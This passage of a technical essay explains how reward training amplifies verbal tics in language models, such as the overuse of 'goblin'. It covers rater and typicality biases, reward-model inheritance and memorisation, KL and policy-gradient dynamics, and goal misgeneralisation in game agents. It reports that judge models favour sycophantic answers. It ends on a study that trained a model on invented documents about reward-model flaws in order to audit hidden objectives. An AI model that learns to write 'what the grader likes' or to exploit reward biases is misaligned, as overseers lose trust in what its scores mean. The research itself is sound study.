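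Taken at face value, 52.4% corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 points between two abstracts that differ in many words. A company reading through its raters' choices probably wouldn't notice this gap, but training could still pick it up from enough comparisons and apply it to every response. Llama 3 was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so a word can gain weight in the same way.

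Neither experiment explains why raters would like these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that a hurried person reading about an unfamiliar subject may take certain words as a sign of quality. Age could also matter, because raters tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

### Raters' liking for typical text

People may also prefer an answer because it is the kind of thing they expect to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite findings from psychology that people tend to like familiar things more and to judge easily processed text as more truthful. They write the reward as

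r = r_true + α ln π_ref + ε

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that a base model would write it, and ε is noise. The coefficient α measures how much people favour typical text regardless of how useful it is.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they used Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure predictability and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

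The estimate assumes that an answer's real value lies only in its correctness. A well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more useful than a disorganised one that is equally correct. If so, α partly measures good writing, and the bias is smaller than it appears.

A positive α would make training shift probability towards whatever the starting model already tended to say. Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally good answers, the fully trained policy gives each answer its starting probability raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For example, suppose four equally good creature metaphors have starting probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If γ is 2, the most likely metaphor rises to 53% and the least likely falls to 3%. If γ is 5, the most likely rises to 79%.

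This effect could explain why one of the paper's models told the same coffee joke five times out of five. But the size of the effect can't be determined from these data, because the estimates of α can't simply be put into the formula for γ. The researchers measured predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

If typicality is the main cause of a fixation, the starting model should already have favoured the word in that context. This seems plausible for names in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions that Gemma keeps using the name Elara and other models keep using Elias, and it cites typicality bias as a root cause of such narrowing. Typicality explains "nuanced" less well, because Llama's base model used that word less than once per million words, and raising probabilities to a power should usually make a rare word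 rarer.

Researchers also disagree about whether preference data cause the narrowing. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists two rival explanations. One is typicality bias, in which raters prefer typical text. The other is sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on answers that were already likely, and this could happen even if raters had no such preference. Knowing when in training the variety is lost could help to settle the question. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO, which trains on preference data, reduced it. That would suggest the preference data are responsible. But *Sample What You Say* cites another study in which models asked to pick at random became more repetitive at every stage of post-training. If that pattern is general, preference data can't be the whole cause.

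### Preferences inherited from the language model

A reward model also starts with whatever associations its underlying language model has. Training on comparisons may correct some of these associations, but it can do little about words that seldom appear in the comparisons.

Brian Christian and several colleagues found that two reward models favoured different words, even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model that started from Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one that started from Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

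Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same pattern more widely by testing ten leading reward models on 54 variations of the question, half of them about the worst thing rather than the greatest. For the greatest thing, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma ones ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

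The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during early training, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they varied the amount of data, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference. That many did not close the gap between these reward models and ones that started from Alibaba's Qwen.

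More data may not always solve the problem. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used a training method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, and Christian and colleagues think it may also have preserved the model's biases.

These results concern broad themes in one-word answers, so they don't show that a reward model can inherit a preference for goblins. But an inherited preference for goblins would probably last longer than one for love or freedom, because few comparisons mention a goblin and fewer still compare one with a gnome. If the raters' choices contain almost no information about which creature is better, the language model's associations could determine which one the reward model scores higher.

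This could matter most when a developer builds the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained model. The reward model might then tend to give high scores to words that the policy already tends to write. The effect would resemble typicality bias, but it could occur even if no rater preferred typical text.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for preferences that come from the way a dataset was put together. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of the data, so that each comparison was in the training set 20 times and left out 5 times. They measured how strongly a comparison was memorised by how much more probability the model gave to the right answer when it had trained on that comparison than when it hadn't.

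One of the datasets, PRISM, contains about 58,000 comparisons between answers from 21 language models. Which models wrote the answers was one of the strongest predictors of whether the reward model memorised a comparison. The reward model's input did not include the names of the models, so it must have relied on differences in style. It learned to score the styles of popular models highly, and it memorised the comparisons that a popular model had lost.

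This suggests another way for a verbal tic to earn a reward. Suppose raters prefer a certain model because it is accurate, and that model also tends to name its characters Elara. A reward model that has learned to score that model's style highly may then score Elara highly too, and a new model trained on that reward could pick up the name. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test individual words, so this remains a conjecture. Researchers could check it fairly easily by testing whether the words a reward model scores highly are also characteristic of the models that won most often in its training data.

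In the other dataset, COMMUNITY, all the answers in each comparison come from a single model. On this dataset, the reward model memorised choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and they did not differ from other participants in their English or their topics. The researchers conclude that the reward model had learned a pattern caused by how the data were collected, rather than what people want in general.

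In both datasets, the reward model also relied too heavily on simple signs of quality. It tended to favour longer answers in new comparisons, and it got the exceptions right mainly by memorising them. It memorised comparisons with a clear winner better than close calls. This makes a preference for a particular word harder to remove, because two answers that differ only in wording will usually be a close call.

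The study measures associations and cannot establish what causes them. Its estimates for unseen comparisons rest on only five training runs each. The researchers repeated a reduced version of the study with a larger Llama model and reached the same conclusions.

### When a language model acts as judge

A reward model can learn to favour a word from biased comparisons, but a prompted judge can favour one even if nobody has collected comparisons for the task. If the rubric asks whether an answer is playful, the score depends on what the judge associates with "playful". If the playful writing in its training data often features goblins, mentioning one could raise the score even when the joke is poor.

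To fix a biased reward model, a developer has to change the comparisons it was trained on and train it again. With a judge, the developer can rewrite the rubric in a few minutes, for example to say that stock fantasy creatures do not count as wit. But the source of a judge's preference is harder to find, because it could be anywhere in the judge's training.

Language models used as judges have preferences that people do not share. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs of answers to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about half. The models also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

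It is less certain that associations with a rubric word caused this. The three judges had been through preference training, so biased comparisons could have affected them indirectly. A better test would keep the answers the same and change one word of the rubric. If mentioning goblins raised the score for "playful" but not for "witty" or "clear", the association with "playful" would be the likely cause.

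OpenAI calls the Nerdy reward a "goblin-affine reward signal" but has not published what kind of reward it was. Press coverage does not identify it either. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, for example, refers only to a "reward signal".

The reward may be more likely to have come from a judge than from a reward model. OpenAI already had a written description of the Nerdy personality, which it could easily have turned into a rubric, whereas a reward model would have needed many comparisons between nerdy answers. This evidence is only circumstantial. If OpenAI used a reward model, it could look for the cause by counting how often goblins appeared in the winning answers. If it used a judge, it could score the same answers again without the word "playful" in the rubric.

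## How training multiplies what is both present and rewarded

How often a trained model mentions goblins depends on how much the reward favours them, how often the starting model mentioned them, how strong the KL penalty is and how long training runs. Two simplified models of training show how these factors combine. One describes where training with a KL penalty would settle if it ran long enough, and the other describes how the language model changes during training without a penalty. They make different predictions for words that earn equal rewards.

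### Where training settles under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the aim of training is to find the policy π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π, π_start)

where π_start is the starting model. For any one prompt, the best policy gives each response y the probability

π*(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the response's reward, exp(x) means e to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this standard result to predict the effect of a new reward without training on it.

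The reward therefore multiplies what is already there. If the starting model gives a response a probability of zero, no reward can raise it.

The same holds for a single word. Suppose that answers with a goblin score u higher than answers without one, and that the two groups have the same spread of scores otherwise. It is easiest to work with the odds of a goblin, p/(1 − p), where p is its prevalence:

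final odds = starting odds × exp(u/β)

| Starting prevalence | u/β = 1 | u/β = 3 | u/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |

For a rare word, the odds and the prevalence are nearly equal, so the 175% rise in "goblin" that OpenAI measured after the launch of GPT-5.1 would require exp(u/β) to be 2.75, or u/β to be about 1.01. The 52% rise in "gremlin" would require u/β to be about 0.42. If β were 0.1, the uplifts u would be 0.10 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

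This illustrates how small a preference could be enough. It is not an estimate for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has not published β or confirmed that it used a KL penalty, and its percentages cover all of ChatGPT, not just the Nerdy personality.

The condition about the spread of scores matters because the average uplift alone doesn't determine how the odds change. Suppose β is 0.1 and every plain answer scores 0.7, while half of the goblin answers score 0.9 and half score 0.5. The uplift is zero, but the exponential raises the weight of the high-scoring goblin answers by more than it lowers the weight of the low-scoring ones, so the odds of a goblin rise 3.8-fold. A style of joke that sometimes works very well and sometimes fails could therefore spread even if it doesn't raise the average score.

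When u/β is large, the starting model hardly matters. With u/β at 10, a word that starts at 0.1% ends at 96%. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) describes an early case, from before ChatGPT, in which researchers at OpenAI rewarded a GPT model for text that a sentiment model scored as positive, and accidentally trained it too hard. Its stories then ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model broke off its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

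Weddings fit the formula well. They are common in stories, so the starting model must have written about them fairly often, and the sentiment model presumably scored them above other happy events. But this is an anecdote without figures, and the same post shows how easily people can blame the wrong kind of training. It originally attributed the narrow habits of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a correction acknowledges that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. The wedding parties are still an example of reward training.

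### The path without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, so the question is how fast training reaches it. In the simplest case, a prompt has two possible answers. One mentions a goblin and has probability p, and the other is plain and scores g less. The average reward is pg above the plain answer's score, so the goblin answer's advantage is (1 − p)g and the plain answer's is −pg.

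A language model computes its probabilities from internal scores called logits. With two answers, the logarithm of the odds, L, is the goblin answer's logit minus the plain answer's. Plain policy-gradient training changes each logit in proportion to how often the answer comes up, multiplied by its advantage. The goblin answer's logit therefore rises at the rate kg p(1 − p), where k is a learning constant, and the plain answer's logit falls at the same rate. Together they give

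dL/dt = 2kg p(1 − p)

Growth is slow when p is small because few rollouts mention goblins. It is also slow when p is close to 1 because most rollouts mention them, so mentioning one gives little advantage over the average.

Solving the equation gives the time that a word needs to reach a prevalence of one half. If its starting odds are o, the time is

T = (1/o − o + 2 ln(1/o)) / (2kg)

A word that starts at 1% takes about 54/(kg) to reach one half, and a word that starts at 0.1% takes about 506/(kg), more than nine times as long. If training stops when the more common word reaches one half, the rarer one will have risen only from 0.1% to 0.11%, even though it earned the same reward.

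The growth is also very uneven. A word needs 54 units of time to get from 1% to 50%. It takes the first 26 to reach 2%, but fewer than 7 to go from 10% to 50%. Developers who check a model early in training could easily miss a habit that is about to spread. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the same form to forecast changes in the behaviour of the company's own model.

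### Words that earn the same reward

The two simplified models predict different outcomes if jokes about gnomes and goblins score equally well. Suppose the starting model mentions a goblin in 2% of its answers and a gnome in 1%, and both kinds of answer outscore plain ones by the same amount. The table compares the predictions at the points where half of all answers, and then 99%, mention one of the creatures.

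| | Goblin | Gnome | Plain | Goblins per gnome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2 |
| Half creatures, policy gradient | 43% | 7% | 50% | 6 |
| Half creatures, KL optimum | 33% | 17% | 50% | 2 |
| 99% creatures, policy gradient | 97% | 2% | 1% | 50 |
| 99% creatures, KL optimum | 66% | 33% | 1% | 2 |

At the KL optimum, equal rewards multiply the probabilities of the goblin and gnome answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays at two to one. In policy-gradient training, each answer's logit grows in proportion to how often the answer comes up, so the goblin's logit starts out growing twice as fast as the gnome's. This makes goblins relatively more common, which widens the difference further.

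In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove this for any number of options. If options i and j have probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j, the logarithm of p_i/p_j changes at a rate proportional to p_i a_i − p_j a_j. When every option earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, on average, training changes nothing. Their conclusion that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, even when rewards are equal, is therefore too strong. If goblins and gnomes earn the same reward, goblins can become more common relative to gnomes only while the model still gives plain answers, which earn less, for both to replace.

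They also tested their explanation on a grid with several equally good destinations. With ordinary GRPO, most attempts went to one of them. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, which removes the advantage of being common, the attempts spread across all the good destinations. On the two-dimensional grid, the error in the distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003, which supports frequency as the cause of the collapse. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

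In a run with a KL penalty, the ratio between the uses of two equally good synonyms can grow and then shrink. Early in training, the policy is still close to the starting model and the penalty is slight, so the more common word gains on the other. If training continues long enough, the ratio returns to its starting value. Many runs stop before then, and in those runs the best guess for which synonym the model will favor is the one the starting model already uses most in that kind of answer.

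But these calculations assume that each answer has its own logit, which an update to other answers affects only through competition. In a real network, all the answers depend on the same weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, express the effect of this as

change in ln π(i) ≈ η × A_j × K_ij

where η is the learning rate, A_j is the advantage of the answer j that the algorithm is reinforcing, and K_ij measures how similar the two answers are in the way they depend on the weights. If K_ij is positive, rewarding answer j also makes answer i more likely. The researchers compared correct solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pairs of solutions that used the same method had much more positive values of K than pairs that used different methods, whose values were close to zero or negative.

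Goblins and gremlins may be similar enough that rewarding a model for mentioning one makes it mention both more often, so that they grow together instead of competing. This is closer to what OpenAI saw, since its models came to overuse a whole family of creatures. The same pattern would also make sense if the reward favoured each creature separately. Huang and colleagues studied problem-solving methods, not words, so their results can't show which of these happened.

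### Where real training departs from the formulas

The KL formula implies that we can predict a policy trained on the sum of two rewards by combining the log-probabilities of two policies trained on one reward each. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. When the rewards came from reward models, the predicted policies achieved between 78% and 108% of the reward gain from actual training. This is reasonable evidence for the formula, at least for a small model trained with a penalty.

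The predictions were too weak for policies trained with GRPO on rewards that a program computes from the text, such as vocabulary diversity, until the researchers strengthened them. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which discards the scale of the reward. In the example with only two answers, this cancels g completely, so an uplift of 0.01 would spread goblins as fast as an uplift of 0.3. In practice, other differences between answers also affect the scores, so the rate of spread depends on how large the uplift is compared with those differences. Reflection therefore measures g in standard deviations.

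Hamidieh and colleagues also acknowledge that real training may use no KL penalty or may stop before the optimum. Even with a penalty, the reference model can change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called ProRL that periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. If each round of training reached the optimum, it would multiply the odds of a word by exp(u/β). With u/β at 1, three rounds would multiply the odds by about 20, compared with 2.7 for one round.

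Many algorithms stop reinforcing a token within an update once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. At 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, but one with a probability of 0.1% can gain only 0.02. ProRL also sets this limit higher, which helps rare tokens in particular.

Researchers disagree about how well a KL penalty prevents a model from concentrating on one strategy. Huang and colleagues prove that a penalty of fixed strength β cannot prevent this if one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by a large enough margin relative to β. This agrees with the formula, in which a large u/β outweighs the starting odds. In their mathematics experiments, GRPO eventually collapsed both with and without a KL penalty. But the theorem requires one strategy to have a higher reward, so it doesn't apply to two creature words that receive exactly the same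 reward.

### Words that hitchhike on good answers

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so training can reinforce a word that adds nothing to the reward if it appears in answers that score well.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers contain a joke, and a joke adds 0.2 to an answer's score. Goblins appear in 10% of the answers with jokes and 1% of the others, which makes 2.8% overall. Mentioning a goblin does not itself change the score. But about 71% of the answers with goblins contain a joke, compared with 19% of the answers without. Answers that mention goblins therefore score 0.11 higher on average.

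Early in training, this uplift has the same effect as a real preference for goblins, but the two differ later. At the KL optimum, training multiplies the probability of every joke by the same factor, so goblins still appear in 10% of jokes. Even if every answer included a joke, only 10% of answers would mention goblins, whereas a word that the reward itself favours could spread to nearly every answer. A rise from 2.8% to 10% is still an increase of more than 250%, so hitchhiking can produce a noticeable tic.

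The limit is less reliable for policy-gradient training that stops early. If goblin jokes are the most common kind of joke, training can widen their lead over other jokes that score equally well, as it did for goblins over gnomes. A word that at first spreads only because it appears in rewarded jokes can therefore end up in far more than its original share of the jokes, even if the reward never favours the word itself.

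This is why OpenAI's comparison of rollouts can't prove that the word itself earned the higher reward. In the example, such a comparison gives an uplift of 0.11 even though the true effect is zero. If the same answer were scored again with a gnome in place of the goblin, the score would stay the same if only the joke mattered and fall if the reward favoured goblins.

The edit has to preserve the joke, which is hard. If "filthy little goblin" is funnier than "filthy little gnome", the score may fall because the joke is worse. Testing several substitutes would help, as would replacing gnomes with goblins in answers that originally mentioned gnomes.

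Measuring the uplift repeatedly during training gives another clue. In the example, once 90% of answers contain a joke, the uplift for goblins falls from 0.11 to 0.02, because nearly all the answers without goblins now contain jokes. If the reward favoured the word itself, part of the uplift would remain no matter how common jokes became.

Comparing rollouts is arguably the better way to predict whether a word will soon become more common, because training responds to the same correlation. The edited pair is more useful for deciding what to fix. If "goblin" merely tends to appear alongside something else the reward favors, there is no preference for goblins to remove from the reward.

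### Experiments that change the starting model

The most direct way to test whether starting prevalence matters is to change it and keep the reward the same. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using the line from the film *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates. The reward was 1 if a response contained the exact quote and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length.

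Before the reward training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on a mixture of film quotes in which 20% of the examples were the target quote. They fine-tuned another copy to make the target quote less likely, and left a third unchanged. The table shows how often the models produced the target quote in 10,000 samples.

| Model | Unchanged, before | Unchanged, after | Tuned towards quote, before | Tuned towards quote, after |
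|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All of the copies tuned away from the quote started at 0.00% and stayed there. The largest model also failed to learn the quote without fine-tuning, but learned it perfectly after a little. Since the reward was the same each time, this is strong evidence that a reward can only reinforce behavior the model already produces at least occasionally.

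Clay and colleagues say Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely without the fine-tuning. That is fair for a task in which the model should always produce the quote, but a rise from 0.48% to 10% would be very large for a verbal tic.

The runs don't all seem to have reached the KL optimum. If they had, with the same reward and the same β, training would have multiplied the odds of the quote by the same factor in each run. For Qwen2-1.5B, the factor was about 2.3 in the unchanged copy and 143 in the copy tuned towards the quote.

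The two-option growth equation fits the slow starters better. By this equation, the unchanged Qwen2-1.5B needed about 92/(kg) of training to go from 0.31% to 0.71%, and Qwen3-1.7B needed about 102/(kg) to go from 0.48% to 10%. Nearly the same amount of training could therefore explain two very different outcomes. The agreement may be partly luck, because sampling error alone makes the first figure uncertain by about 30 and the second by about 15, and k may differ between the models. The equation also fits poorly near 100%. By its estimate, Qwen2-7B would need more than 500/(kg) of training to reach 99.9%, but the model converged quickly after a plateau of 40 steps.

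How much a behavior grows in training depends on how it is rewarded as well as how common it was at the start. In a second experiment, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition math problem that it originally solved in 3.92% of 128 attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the film quote. When they rewarded only the correct final answer, the success rate stalled at 10.2%. The rate rose to 92.2% when they had a language model give partial credit for intermediate steps. In the film task, partial credit for text that resembled the quote raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%.

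Partial credit makes it riskier to assume that a word is safe because the starting model never uses it. If a judge gives a slightly higher score for any animal in a metaphor, and a higher one for a scruffy or disreputable animal, training could move step by step towards an animal that the starting model almost never mentioned. If the judge scored only the final word, that animal might never appear in a rollout. Even with partial credit, the copy that Clay and colleagues had tuned away from the right mathematical answer learned some of the steps but never solved the problem in 128 attempts.

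In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) varied which methods a model had learned, rather than how often it produced one answer. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and an invented arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems required the model to carry out a series of operations, which is easiest forwards, and others required it to recover the original number from the result, which is easiest backwards.

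The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or an even mixture. All three solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copy with both methods reached at least 95%, while the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. The copy with both methods had at first chosen between them at random, but during training it learned which one suited each kind of problem. The researchers saw no new method emerge in any run.

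They also changed the mix of problems during reinforcement learning. When 75% of the problems suited the forward method, the model came to use it in about 75% of its solutions, and when 90% did, it used the method in about 90%. How common a habit becomes therefore depends on the prompts as well as the reward and the starting model. A developer who added more requests for playful answers would probably get more goblins overall, even if the goblin rate for each kind of request stayed the same.

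The even mix shows that an average uplift can be misleading here too. With half of each kind of problem, neither method had much of an advantage overall, and each still appeared in about half of the solutions. Training had changed the model's choice of method on almost every kind of problem, but those totals didn't show it. The study used three runs per condition. Because the researchers had deliberately made both methods common, it can't show what happens to a word that starts out rare. But the same measurement problem could arise for goblins if a reward favoured them in jokes and penalised them in technical explanations.

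## Which concept is learned when several fit the reward

The calculations so far assume that training reinforces a particular word. But a model can also learn something broader, such as mentioning whimsical creatures, being playful, or writing whatever the grader likes. If every high-scoring answer in training is a joke about a goblin, all of these concepts predict the same rewards, so we can't tell from the rewards which one the model has learned. The concepts lead to different answers only in situations that training did not cover. The table gives an answer that would fit each concept.

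| Situation | "Mention goblins" | "Mention a whimsical creature" | "Be playful" | "Write what the grader likes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful explanation of a bug, as in training | Goblin joke | Goblin joke | Goblin joke | Goblin joke |
| Playful story set at sea | Goblin | Sea monster | Puns, with or without a creature | Whatever seems likely to score well |
| Letter of condolence | Goblin | Some creature | Misplaced joke | Solemn letter |
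| Explanation of a bug, with a note that the grader dislikes creatures | Goblin joke | Creature joke | Any joke | Joke without creatures |

Here, "the model has learned a concept" means only that the concept predicts what the model writes in new situations. A model can also learn a mixture of concepts, such as mentioning goblins mainly when it is being playful. OpenAI's models overused the words "raccoon" and "pigeon" as well as "goblin", which is evidence that they didn't learn the narrowest concept, unless the reward favoured each word separately.

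### The coin at the end of the level

Much of the evidence comes from simple video games, where researchers can move the goal and watch where a trained agent goes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and reaching it was the only way to earn a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin.

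The agent's success rate can hide which concept it learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference came from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin. Counting goblins has the same weakness, because a high count is compatible with several concepts.

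A few training examples can be enough to separate two concepts. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it elsewhere. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level taught the agent to find them anywhere. Some concepts are harder to separate. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

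Different parts of one system can also learn different concepts from the same rewards. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward remained. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, where the coin usually was, and gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching it. But the policy had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

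### Easy concepts and reliable ones

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when the substitutes are simpler or earn feedback more often. In one of their games, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good guide to reward. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

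*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which feature a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers generated examples from two classes, with two features that helped to tell the classes apart. The "core" feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was no more reliable, but the researchers made it more available by strengthening its signal.

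When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the shortcut. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, they relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even when it was right only 85% of the time. That classifier would make some use of both features. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks had more of it. A standard image network also relied too much on the shortcut when it was the colour of a larger shape.

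A concept can be readily available to a language model even if the model rarely mentions it. For example, a starting model might seldom mention goblins but have a well-developed concept of whimsical creatures that a small update could connect to many kinds of answer. If that concept is easier to use than "be funny", training could favour it even if jokes without creatures get slightly more reward. The comparison with Hermann and colleagues' work is only an analogy, because they studied classifiers learning from fixed labels, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning changes the mix of answers it learns from.

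Developers may also be wrong about which concepts are competing. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a different explanation.

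The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it using either one. An agent that uses the green grid will also find a green line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the mazes they saw. The apparent preference for colour over shape therefore depended partly on which colour channel each agent happened to learn to use.

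The colour channel explains only part of the agents' preferences. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Visibility may also have affected the original experiment, because shrinking the images for the agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time.

The table of goblin concepts could have the same problem, because a language model may use some feature of its own that produces goblins, raccoons and pigeons but matches none of the column headings. A single training run also may not show the usual outcome. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

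### What earlier training leaves behind

A language model already has concepts from earlier training before training on a new reward begins. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of earlier training on 298 maze agents. They trained some agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and trained others first on one object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

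The agents mostly made consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in the training required this. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores correctly predicted 89.7% of the agent's clear preferences in the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but this depended on the features. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained on a red diamond favoured red objects over diamonds.

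The effects of the first stage persisted through the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If it is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on an object raises its v towards a target. Each of the object's features gains value at a fitted learning rate, with some spillover between features.

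The table below uses their fitted numbers to calculate what different training sequences should produce. It assumes that the agent starts with no preferences and that each stage runs until it reaches the target. The values are scaled so that the last object trained on has a total value of 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
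| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

An agent already trained on red diamonds values red, so it needs to learn less to start reaching red crosses. The cross shape ends up with a value of only 0.25, compared with 0.67 for an agent trained on red crosses alone. The diamond shape keeps nearly all of its value, even though training on red crosses never rewarded it.

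With 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, the model correctly predicted 87.7% of clear preferences. Excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.0%. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was barely higher on training sequences left out of the fitting. With all attempts included, a version given only the last stage of training scored 77.3%, and one given every stage but not their order scored 87.1%. An agent's training history therefore mattered a lot, but the order of the stages mattered little on average. Order had strong effects mainly when the two objects shared a feature.

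These results come from small image-processing networks, with one training run for each sequence. Another random seed might have changed some agents' preferences, as it did in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work. The preference for shapes may also be specific to this kind of network.

### Learning what reward models like

Unlike maze agents, language models can learn from text how developers train them. In principle, this lets a language model learn "write what the grader likes" rather than a list of separate habits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up the conditions for this by continuing the pretraining of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and penalise advice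 to see a doctor.

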